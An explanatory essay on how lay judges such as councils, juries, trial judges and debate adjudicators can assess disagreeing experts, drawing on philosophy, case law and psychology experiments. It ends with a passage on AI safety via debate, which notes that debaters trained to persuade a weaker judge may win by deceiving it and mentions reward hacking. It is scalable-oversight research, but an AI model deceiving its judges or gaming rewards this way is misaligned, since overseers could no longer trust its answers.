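Goldman says that doing better in the exchange takes more than debating skill, but a novice has trouble telling the two apart. A bad rebuttal takes no longer to say than a good one, and a councillor who can't assess either will think that both objections have been answered. Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since an engineer who answers at once may have thought about the objection before. He finds these signs much more tenuous, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses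 can seem better informed than they are. He cites Brewer's *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998) for the point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did when the sophists taught rhetoric for a fee in ancient Greece and as they do in courts today.

Suppose a coached engineer comes across better than her uncoached opponent in 90% of hearings when she is right and in 75% when she is wrong. If she comes across better, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the council's confidence in her conclusion should rise from 50% to about 55%. Failing to come across better is much more informative. It happens in 10% of hearings when she is right and 25% when she is wrong, so it should lower the council's confidence from 50% to about 29%. The council would need to know who had been coached to use these figures, but it can at least ask.

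### Other experts, motives and track records

The council could also count how many engineers agree with each side, but Goldman shows that further agreement doesn't always add evidence. Suppose an engineer endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. His endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the council's confidence from 50% to 67%. If a second engineer has the same rates and reaches her opinion independently, the ratios multiply to 4 and confidence rises to 80%. But if she believes whatever the first engineer does, she would have agreed with him whether or not the claim was true, so confidence should stay at 67%. The same holds if she follows him only sometimes, as long as she is equally likely to do so when he is right and when he is wrong. To count her agreement as further evidence, the council needs a reason to think she would have caught some of his mistakes, perhaps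 because she took her own measurements.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One complication is that followers choose whom to follow. If an engineer defers to a colleague because she has seen him be right for twenty years, her deference gives the council some evidence that he is reliable, even though she has never looked at the dam.

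Motives are easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But the gap is still a good reason to find out who is paying each engineer.

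Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence for a novice. He argues that novices can check some past answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves, because a statement can be esoteric (beyond a novice's ability to verify) at one time and exoteric (within it) later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, a novice can check an engineer's forecast of next month's gauge reading when the month is over.

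Forecasts of rare events are less useful. Suppose an engineer has wrongly approved ten dams, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. There is about a 60% chance that none will fail within five years, which would make her record look perfect. The council would learn more from her forecasts of ordinary readings, provided that engineers who are better at predicting readings are also better at judging whether a dam is safe.

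Goldman admits that novices often can't get track records, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look for them. He calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom."

### Are lay choices between experts arbitrary?

Brewer is gloomier. He imagines that two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that somebody proposes to settle the matter by having twelve non-mathematicians listen to both groups and decide. He thinks that many legal systems, including the American one, use procedures disturbingly close to this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

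1. To choose between competing scientific experts without being arbitrary, a person must understand the aims and methods of science.
2. Non-expert judges and juries lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour.
3. Choices made on that basis are "epistemically arbitrary", meaning roughly that the person choosing has no good reason to think the favoured expert is right.
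4. Legal decisions that depend heavily on such choices are therefore often arbitrary too, and a legal system that values the rule of law can't regard them as justified.

Brewer calls the principle behind the last step "intellectual due process".

Goldman's list suggests one reply, that novices can check more than credentials, reputation and demeanour. If a council knows that one engineer's forecasts came true nine times out of ten and another's four times out of ten, it has a reason to prefer the first engineer, even if it doesn't understand how she made her forecasts. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, agrees with the sceptics that no criterion or set of criteria works in every case, but doesn't think this makes every lay choice arbitrary. He thinks people should stop looking for a universal test, because testimony is reliable for different reasons in different cases.

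Other writers accept much of Brewer's diagnosis. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, offers judges a primer on assessing science, which would address the second step by making them less ignorant. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, thinks lay people are incompetent to make expert determinations and that the law should have them look to the community of experts instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts Goldman's criteria as useful guides but argues that applying them well enough to answer the sceptic takes real expertise. To use a track record, for instance, the council has to know which of an engineer's past forecasts were difficult.

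Part of this dispute depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means no better than tossing a coin, Brewer's third step is too strong, because checking for a licence or a financial interest can improve the judge's odds a little. If it means not good enough to decide a lawsuit, the step is much more plausible, since a 60% chance of being right may not justify taking away somebody's money. His argument is hardest to answer when both experts have good credentials and are paid by similar parties, and neither has a record that anyone can check.

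### When one correct person can convince the rest

Not every expert has to ask for trust. Some correct answers are easy to recognize once somebody explains them, and psychologists have studied when this happens. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) said that a group member can demonstrate a correct answer under four conditions, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarize:

1. The group agrees on the verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
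2. The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
4. The others can recognize the correct answer when they see it.

When the correct answer is obvious once somebody proposes it, as in algebra, one member who has it can usually convince the group. Psychologists call this "truth wins". When the answer is less obvious, as in vocabulary or general knowledge, that member generally needs an ally. When nobody can demonstrate an answer, as with mock jury verdicts, the largest faction tends to win. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens an article on group judgment with a quotation saying that groups do about as well as their average member on tasks of this last kind.

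The Wason selection task shows how large the benefit of discussion can be. In a standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people pick E and 4. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites a 1998 experiment in which 10% to 20% of people solved the task alone and 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups.

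"Truth wins" may not explain all of this improvement. If 20% of people can solve the task alone, a random group of five has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and if 15% can, the chance is 56%. Some groups probably built the answer from partial insights. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber say that groups can do this.

People who are right might also win discussions because they are confident. To separate arguments from confidence, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice, no authority and no words like "obviously". Of the students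 who had answered wrongly and then read an argument for the correct answer, 45% switched to it. No student with a correct answer switched to a wrong one.

In later experiments by the same researchers, the least confident people were as likely to change their minds as the most confident. The group member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those who were convinced could then solve new problems of the same kind, which suggests they had understood the argument and weren't just giving in. The results were similar for adults and ten-year-olds.

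People can follow a good argument and ignore confidence, but they don't always do so. Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most, and they report that confidence misleads people in other cases. In a 1997 experiment, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted the right answer, but 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong one.

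Discussion also seems to matter. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could argue about it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all.

### Which conditions fail at the dam hearing?

The fourth condition fails most clearly. Someone who didn't think of the answer 5 cents can still check it by adding $0.05 to $1.05, but a councillor who hears the correct analysis of a clay core has no similar way to check it, and a wrong analysis might sound equally good to her.

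The first condition is doubtful as well. The councillors may agree that engineering is the right way to settle the question, but they don't know the methods, and the two engineers may disagree about which method to use. The second condition can fail even for experts, because nobody has seen the inside of the embankment and there may not be enough information to work out the answer.

The third condition may not be met, even though one of the engineers is presumably right. An engineer who is right by luck has nothing to demonstrate, and one who could convince another engineer in ten minutes may be unable to convince the council in a day. The hearing also gives the engineer who is wrong a reason not to admit it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help when people disagree but have common incentives. The councillors have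 a common incentive because they all want a safe dam, but the engineers' incentives may differ.

The conditions can still hold for a single step in a dispute. Suppose both engineers agree that the spillway must be able to release 400 cubic metres of water a second, and that each of its five gates releases 70. Any councillor can work out that the gates together release only 350. The critic can therefore demonstrate that the spillway is too small, even if he can't demonstrate anything about the clay.

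### Real and apparent contradictions

A plain contradiction is a step of this kind. The councillors know that a claim and its denial can't both be true, they have heard both statements, the critic is eager to point out the clash, and they can recognize it when he does. Technical contradictions are harder, because an engineer can use the same words for different things. Suppose the defender makes these two statements:

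- **Morning:** "Seepage through the foundations is 12 litres a second, which is below the limit of 15."
- **Afternoon:** "Seepage through the foundations is 18 litres a second, which is above the limit."

In one version of the story, she writes in her report that both figures describe the dam today, with the reservoir full and 30 metres deep. The flow can't be 12 and 18 at once, so the figures really do contradict each other.

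In the other version, according to the report, the instruments measured 12 litres when the water was 20 metres deep, and she forecasts 18 litres for 30 metres. She assumes that seepage through the foundations is proportional to water depth, which gives 12 × 30/20 = 18. Her statements are consistent, and the afternoon figure follows from the morning one given that assumption.

The council hears the same two sentences in both versions and can tell the versions apart only from the report. The consistent version should worry the council more, because there the defender is warning that the dam will exceed its limit when it fills up. If the council checked only whether she had contradicted herself, it would clear her and miss the warning.

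Any councillor can check the multiplication, but not the assumption behind it. If the critic says seepage here grows with the square of the depth, the forecast becomes 12 × (30/20)², or 27 litres, and the council can't tell which engineer's formula is better.

The two figures could also differ for innocent reasons other than a change of assumptions. The defender might be using one term in two senses, with 12 litres counting only the water that reaches a drain and 18 litres counting all of it. Or both figures might be rough estimates of the same flow, each with a margin of 4 litres. The ranges would then be 8 to 16 and 14 to 22, so a true flow of 15 litres would fit both. The council can see that the ranges overlap but can't tell whether 4 litres is an honest margin, so it would find it very hard to catch an engineer who always claims a wide one.

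Trudy Govier's 1985 chapter *The Social Epistemology of Argument* describes the philosopher Douglas Walton's view that the burden of proof shifts to people who seem not to practise what they preach. They have to show that the inconsistency is only apparent, that they have changed their behaviour, or that they have an excuse. A similar rule would suit the council. When two technical statements appear to clash, the engineer should have to explain how both can be true.

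A clever engineer can invent a distinction on the spot, so the council also needs a way to test her explanation. It can check whether her report made the distinction before anyone challenged her. It can also ask the critic whether he accepts the explanation. He would rather not accept it, so if he does, the council has good reason to believe the contradiction was only apparent. If he rejects it, the council learns less, because he might have rejected a good explanation too.

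### Ignore the argument or engage with it?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recommends ignoring many arguments that one can't assess. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he discusses a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander came to think that this skill would be terrible for most people to have. He expects that he could win an argument with an uneducated person whether or not he was right, so that person would be wise not to believe him.

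He had been in the same position. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox chronology of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. When he read the rebuttals, they seemed obviously correct too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that his sense of conviction was not evidence about ancient history, and that he should stick with the mainstream view however good the next argument sounded.

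This is sound advice for anyone who finds false arguments convincing as often as true ones, because being convinced is then no evidence that an argument is true (the likelihood ratio is 1). Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and gives up on it mainly when he faces carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about.

The case for engaging with arguments draws on the group experiments, where someone who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong would have kept the wrong answer by ignoring all arguments. Hugo Mercier argues that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own, and that outcomes improve with more debate and more conflict of opinion. People also seem to underrate discussion. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people from several countries to estimate how much group discussion improves performance on the Wason task.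 People in every sample guessed too low, including psychologists who study reasoning.

How easily a person should be persuaded depends on how well they can tell good arguments from bad ones on the question at hand, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. On the bat-and-ball problem, arguments for the right answer often persuaded people who had it wrong, while arguments for the wrong answer persuaded nobody who had it right. On ancient chronology, every argument persuaded Alexander. The same person should therefore be easy to persuade about the bat-and-ball problem and nearly impossible to persuade about ancient chronology.

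A council can find out roughly which situation it is in by having the councillors write down how confident they are after each engineer speaks, then compare notes at the end. If they always swing towards whoever spoke last, they are in Alexander's position and should give little weight to their final opinions. Steady confidence proves less, since they may just have made up their minds early.

Ignoring arguments also works better when there is an established view to fall back on. Alexander could go back to what most historians believe, but the council has only general knowledge, such as how often dams of this type turn out to be unsafe. It would be a mistake to rely only on that rate and ignore the shortfall at the spillway, which any councillor can verify. It makes sense for the council to discount the parts of the engineers' arguments that only specialists can follow, but it should still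 follow the parts it can check.

### The cost of making experts explain themselves

The council could demand reasons it can understand, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "Transparency Is Surveillance" (2021) that such demands can damage the expertise they are meant to monitor. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can follow. If they must justify their decisions to the public, they may make up simpler reasons and go on deciding as before. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already warned about this deception. Nguyen adds that the damage can be worse when the monitoring works, because experts who can't hide their real reasons may start to act only on reasons that the public will accept.

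Suppose the critic is worried about a faint pattern across forty pressure gauges, a pattern he took years to learn to recognize. He can't explain it to the council, so he talks about a crack in the concrete that everyone can see, though he knows it is harmless. The defender shows that the crack is harmless, and the council concludes that the dam is safe. At the next dam, the critic may spend his time photographing cracks and not look closely at the gauges.

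Nguyen doesn't reject monitoring experts, because demanding public reasons from them also exposes bias and corruption. He thinks oversight and expertise conflict, and that people have to decide how much expertise to give up for more oversight. His argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how much expertise is lost.

The council could avoid some of the loss by having the critic explain the gauges to a third engineer, who can follow his real reasons and report whether they are sound. That engineer would meet Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition, which the councillors don't. But the council would then have to trust her, and Goldman's questions about independence, motives and track record would apply to her too.

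## What standards do courts and debating contests set for lay judges?

The town council can bring in a third engineer, adjourn for a week or ask the defender which of her statements she withdraws, but American jurors must usually reach a verdict on what the two sides present. To compensate, trial and appeals judges can keep weak expert evidence from the jury and overrule a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached.

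### Real jurors and rational ones

A criminal trial first applies an actual-target test, because the prosecution must convince the real jurors beyond a reasonable doubt. A convicted defendant can then ask a court to apply a possible-target test to the same evidence. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a conviction can stand only if "any rational trier of fact" (a jury, or a trial judge sitting alone) could have found every element of the crime proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The reviewing court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

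Jackson admitted shooting a woman. A Virginia trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted him of first-degree murder, which requires premeditation. Jackson said he had fired warning shots in self-defence and reloaded, and that the gun then went off in a struggle. He also argued that he had been too drunk to plan anything.

Federal courts had generally overturned a state conviction for lack of proof only if there was *no* evidence for some element of the crime. Even with this lenient rule, two courts disagreed about Jackson. One found no evidence of premeditation, while the other thought his reloading and the fact that the victim was shot twice were some evidence of it. The Supreme Court considered the rule too weak, because almost any relevant fact counts as some evidence, and a fact that makes guilt slightly more likely can't by itself remove reasonable doubt. It then applied its own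 stricter test and upheld the conviction.

This test is a much stricter version of the requirement that an argument convince some possible listener, because the listener must be rational and can use only the evidence from the trial. The argument that the dam is safe because a left-handed engineer built it would fail, since nobody has offered any evidence that left-handed engineers build only safe dams.

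The test identifies guilty verdicts that lack evidence for a required part of the charge. Suppose prosecutors charge a defendant with knowingly filing a false safety report. They prove that the report was false but offer no evidence that she knew it. Jurors who have just lost their homes in a flood might convict her anyway, but a court would have to overturn the conviction.

Suppose a colleague lies when he testifies that the defendant told him the report was false. If the jury believes him, the conviction stands, because a rational jury could have done so. The same goes for an expert whose analysis contains a mistake that only specialists would notice. Contradictions between two prosecution witnesses rarely help the defendant on appeal either, because the trier of fact resolves conflicts in the testimony, and the reviewing court assumes it resolved them in the prosecution's favour.

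*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) compared the appeals of people whom DNA tests later cleared with appeals in similar cases that had no DNA exoneration. Outside death-penalty cases, courts reversed roughly one conviction in ten in both groups. Those appeals raised many issues besides the strength of the evidence, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the *Jackson* test. It does suggest that an outsider can infer very little about guilt from the fact that a conviction survived an appeal.

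Courts also disagree about what a rational jury could conclude. In the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Wright v. West* (1992), Virginia's highest court and a federal district court found the evidence sufficient, but a federal appeals court decided that the same evidence failed the *Jackson* test. Read literally, the test's phrase "any rational trier of fact" required the appeals judges to think that everyone who found the evidence sufficient had reached a conclusion no rational person could reach. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court.

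### Deciding that there is nothing for a jury to decide

In civil cases, a trial judge can ask a similar question before a jury hears the evidence. *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986) was a libel suit over magazine articles that portrayed a lobbying group and its founder as neo-Nazis and racists. As public figures, the group and its founder had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the articles were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. The proof had to be clear and convincing, the middle of the three standards that Hanna distinguishes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial judge should end such a case early if no reasonable jury could find malice *by that standard*. A "scintilla" of evidence isn't enough to get to trial, and evidence that would be enough in an ordinary lawsuit may not be either.

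A trial judge who is asked to decide a case without a trial may not judge who is telling the truth. The judge must believe the evidence of the side that wants a trial and draw every justifiable inference in its favour. In *Tolan v. Cotton* (2014), a suit accusing a police officer of excessive force, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't done this.

Justice Brennan dissented in *Anderson*, complaining that he couldn't work out what a trial judge was supposed to do. His complaint has some force, because the majority said that weighing evidence is the jury's job, and it is hard to see how a judge can decide whether evidence could be clear and convincing without weighing it.

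If the people below the dam sue the firm that inspected it, and each side submits a sworn report from a qualified engineer, the trial judge can't end the case because he finds one report more convincing. The dispute will normally go to the jury unless he rules one of the reports inadmissible.

### Screening the experts

The Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case brought by families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. It suggested asking whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The screening is now governed by Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in a version that took effect on December 1, 2023. The side that calls an expert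 must show the trial judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Both engineers can meet these conditions while contradicting each other, because the trial judge is supposed to assess how they reached their conclusions and let the jury decide who is right.

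Law professor Daniel Capra, who assisted the drafting committee, explains the amendment's history in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many courts had treated the second and fourth conditions as matters for the jury. In effect, they admitted testimony if a jury *could* find that the expert had enough data. The amendment explicitly requires trial judges themselves to find it more likely than not that the conditions are met. Many courts had thus been using a possible-target test where the rule called for an actual-target test, with the trial judge as the target. According to *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* (2025), an article in the plaintiffs' lawyers' magazine *Trial*, people still disagreed eighteen months later about whether the amendment had changed anything.

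According to the committee's official note, courts screen expert testimony because jurors may lack the knowledge to tell whether an expert's methods are reliable, or whether the expert's conclusion goes further than the methods allow. Experts have an incentive to overstate their conclusions. Capra quotes a judge's account of a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that an important consideration in choosing an expert was how adamantly the expert supported their side. In his own digest of cases, Capra found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases.

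Capra drafted an explicit ban on overstatement, but the committee rejected it, partly for fear that lawyers would quarrel over words like "definitely", and settled on the fourth condition as a compromise. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, nevertheless describes the amendment as clarifying that trial judges should check for overstatement. It also reports that some federal judges have warned in their opinions against calling witnesses "experts" in front of a jury, because the title alone might give them too much influence.

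### The screener isn't an expert either

Trial judges are lawyers, and most know no more about soil mechanics than the jurors do. In *Daubert*, Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and he suspected that some trial judges wouldn't know either. He didn't think the rules required them to become "amateur scientists". Brewer's criticism that lay choices between scientific experts are arbitrary applies to trial judges as well as juries.

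Surveys suggest that Rehnquist was right to worry. Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few showed a clear understanding of error rates. The psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges either a sound or a flawed version of an expert's study and asked whether they would admit it. The flaws did not reliably affect the judges' decisions.

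Capra gives another example, though he meant it to support stricter screening. The Department of Justice lets its forensic examiners testify to a "source identification" but distinguishes this from a "match". People explained the distinction to Capra at four meetings, and he says he never understood it. He concludes that jurors have no chance of understanding it, and the same reasoning applies to most trial judges.

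A trial judge has some advantages over a jury. He can read written arguments about the method, take weeks to consider them, consult earlier rulings and appoint his own expert. Some overstatements are also easy to catch without scientific knowledge, such as a forensic expert's claim of 100% certainty, which the committee's note advises against when the method is subjective.

How much the jury gains depends on how well the screening separates good evidence from bad. Suppose a trial judge screens 100 sound reports and 100 flawed ones. If he admits 80 of the sound reports and 40 of the flawed ones, the share of flawed reports falls from a half to a third. If he admits 60 of each, half of the reports the jurors hear are still flawed, and 40 parties have lost a sound report. A plaintiff can lose the whole case this way, because the remaining evidence may not be enough for a reasonable jury to find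 in the plaintiff's favour.

### Do cross-examination and opposing experts help?

Besides screening, the Court in *Daubert* relied on cross-examination and opposing evidence to deal with testimony that is "shaky but admissible". Psychologists have tested whether this works on mock jurors, people who read or watch a simulated trial and say how they would decide.

Such procedures can make jurors better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence, or they can make jurors more sceptical of all of it. Only the first makes the jury's belief more informative, as these invented figures show:

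| | Believe sound evidence | Believe flawed evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Jurors become more sceptical | 42% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Jurors become more discerning | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |

If everyone in an experiment sees flawed evidence and cross-examination makes them doubt it, the result is consistent with both of the last two rows. To distinguish them, the experiment has to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the procedure.

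In *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999), mock jurors followed a lawsuit over a sexually hostile workplace, in which an expert described a psychological study. The jurors responded to some features of the study, such as whether it resembled the real situation and whether other scientists accepted it, but not to whether it had measured what it was meant to measure. Cross-examination about the study's scientific weaknesses didn't help them take this into account.

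In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether opposing experts help jurors recognize unreliable expert evidence. Participants read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied the quality of that expert's research. Some participants also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticized the defence expert's methods or gave more standard testimony. Participants who read either version were more likely to convict than those who read no reply, but they were no better at distinguishing good defence research from bad. They had become more sceptical of expert testimony in general, which hurt defendants even when their expert's research was sound.

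Jurors do better with simple flaws. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a harassment case containing one of four versions of a study. The first version was sound. The second had no control group to compare the subjects with, the third had a second difference between the groups that could have explained the result, and in the fourth the experimenter could have influenced the outcome. Participants rated the study without a control group as worse than the sound one, but didn't mark down the other two flawed versions. None of the flaws affected their verdicts. Austin and Kovera (2015) then found that cross-examination could teach jurors about a missing control group, a more encouraging result than the one from 1999.

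It makes sense that the teaching works for control groups in particular. Once a lawyer has asked "Compared with whom?", a juror can see the problem, just as someone who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong can check that 5 cents is right. It is much harder to see whether a study measured what it was supposed to measure, even after somebody has raised the question.

In a later study, *Battling to a Draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) gave about 1,700 adults a case that included a fingerprint match. Defence experts weakened the effect of the match, especially when they had examined the print themselves and disagreed about it. That helps a defendant whom an examiner has wrongly matched to a print. But the study didn't compare correct matches with mistaken ones, so it can't show whether the participants had become more discerning. Chorn and Kovera (2019) state a less encouraging finding in their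 title, *Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions About Psychological Expert Evidence*.

Mock jurors see a shortened trial and know that nobody will go to prison, so real jurors might do better. Most of this research also comes from a small group of researchers and concerns psychological evidence, which jurors may approach differently from engineering evidence. Still, experiments so far offer little support for the claim that the adversarial process sorts good science from bad, except when a lawyer can explain the flaw in a sentence or two.

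### The ordinary intelligent voter

Courts tolerate jurors' lack of specialist knowledge, but debating contests require their judges to decide without it. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two students debate a motion they first saw 15 minutes earlier. Two teams are drawn to argue for the motion and two against. Under WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, judges decide how persuasive each team was within the rules. The manual was first compiled for the 2015 championships in Malaysia and overhauled in 2021. The organizers of the 2026 championships in Sofia prepared the current edition.

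The judges are supposed to ask what would persuade an "ordinary intelligent voter". This voter follows politics and world events, can understand a sophisticated argument and has no settled view on the motion, but isn't a specialist in anything. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), a separate contest for school students, uses the same phrase. Under its guidance, a judge should know current affairs and basic facts but not let specialist knowledge interfere. If a motion requires more knowledge than that, the organizers can supply an information slide, which Rocío Abril describes in a WSDC briefing as a way to "upgrade" the imagined listener. Other contests use slightly different standards. The Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook* tells judges to take the perspective of the average American voter, and warns debaters that heavy jargon may lose them points.

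This is a possible-target test. Like van Inwagen's ideal agnostic, the ordinary intelligent voter is undecided and attentive. But the voter has ordinary knowledge and only seven minutes for each speech, and real judges have a much better chance of predicting the voter's reactions than the ideal agnostic's. For example, a hydrologist who judges a debate about dams only has to pretend to know less than she does.

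A win in a debating contest is very poor evidence that the winning side is right, and it isn't meant to be good evidence. The debaters don't choose their side, and organizers look for motions that either side can win. If the organizers succeed perfectly, the side that is right wins half the time, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose a team claims that dams with clay cores hardly ever fail, and its opponents don't respond. A hydrologist on the panel may know of a dozen failures, but she can't use them, because rebutting the claim is the opponents' job. She should reject a claim that any informed voter would know to be false, such as that no dam has ever failed. Otherwise, she should give the claim as much weight as the team's own reasons and evidence support. An unsupported assertion doesn't become a strong argument because nobody answered it, but it may still win if the other side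 has offered nothing better.

The rules do make it harder for a speaker to avoid objections. During the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents can stand up and offer a "point of information", a question or comment of up to 15 seconds. The speaker should accept at least one, and a speaker who keeps refusing a particular team may look afraid of its arguments. But after making the point, the opponent has to sit down and can follow up only if the speaker accepts another one. A cross-examining lawyer can follow up immediately, which is a large advantage when the first answer sounds good but is evasive.

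The manual also requires the second team on each side to add arguments that are different from the first team's but consistent with them. A team that breaks this rule doesn't automatically lose. Judges consider the breach when assessing how persuasive the team was, and they can handle a contradiction within a single team's case in the same way. If one speaker says that seepage is within limits and her partner says it isn't, the voter won't know which to believe, and any argument that relies on either statement becomes less persuasive, but the team can still win the debate on its point about the spillway.

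The rule makes sense in a contest, where the second team would otherwise have an easy way to beat the first, but it would be a bad rule for a council that wants the truth. If the first team says the gauges work and the second team knows they don't, the second team has to argue around the mistake instead of correcting it. American civil courts, by contrast, let a party make alternative claims that contradict each other. The people below the dam can claim that the firm never inspected the dam and, in case the jury finds that it did, that the inspection was careless.

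## When AI systems debate before a weaker judge, what decides the winner?

Student debaters argue whichever side they are assigned, so winning is almost no evidence that a debater is right. AI debate is also a contest, but it uses different rules in the hope that the debater with the right answer will usually win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for the people supervising them.

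### The rules of the game

In its simplest form, the game goes like this:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems so that they win more often.

The debaters can be copies of one system, which keeps them evenly matched. They choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Once the system is trained, users can ask it a question without holding a debate.

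Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change it, even if the judge feels sure sooner.

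The judge's instructions might be to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes more recent instructions, written for debates about mathematics problems. The judge must decide whether one debater's original answer is correct, and must "Ignore persuasive language." An answer that relies on an advanced theorem without proving it counts as incorrect, because the debater may have invented the theorem. This rule will sometimes reject a correct answer, but a judge who can't look anything up has no easy way to tell a real theorem from a fake one.

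Under instructions like these, debaters are supposed to tell the truth, but their reward depends on what the judge believes. The rule for winning is therefore the weak form of the actual-target test, bare persuasion, with the judge as the target. A debater that wins by fooling the judge gets the same reward as one that wins by being right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training AI systems to be convincing sounds a lot like training them to deceive. Their proposal depends on the assumption that being right is also the best way to convince the judge.

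### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues conjecture that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a lying debater will lose to a competent opponent, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They hope this holds at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They treat the conjecture as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

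The main reason to expect the honest debater to win is that a liar has to fit the lie to everything else the judge might find out, while the opponent needs only one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge didn't see, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot, and it doesn't. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater then reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game.

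Disputes about the photograph are easier to judge because each can end with a single pixel, and anyone can see whether a pixel is green. A dispute about the clay core of a dam may never reach a point that is so easy to check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. This is useful because it shows that more skilful debaters don't automatically help. If the most persuasive answer is false, they will find it more reliably.

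Van Inwagen's ideal debate also has extremely able debaters, but its audience is equally able. In AI debate, the judge is less able than the debaters, so the method needs some way to make their dispute simple enough for the judge to decide.

### Ten choices instead of 1,024 checks

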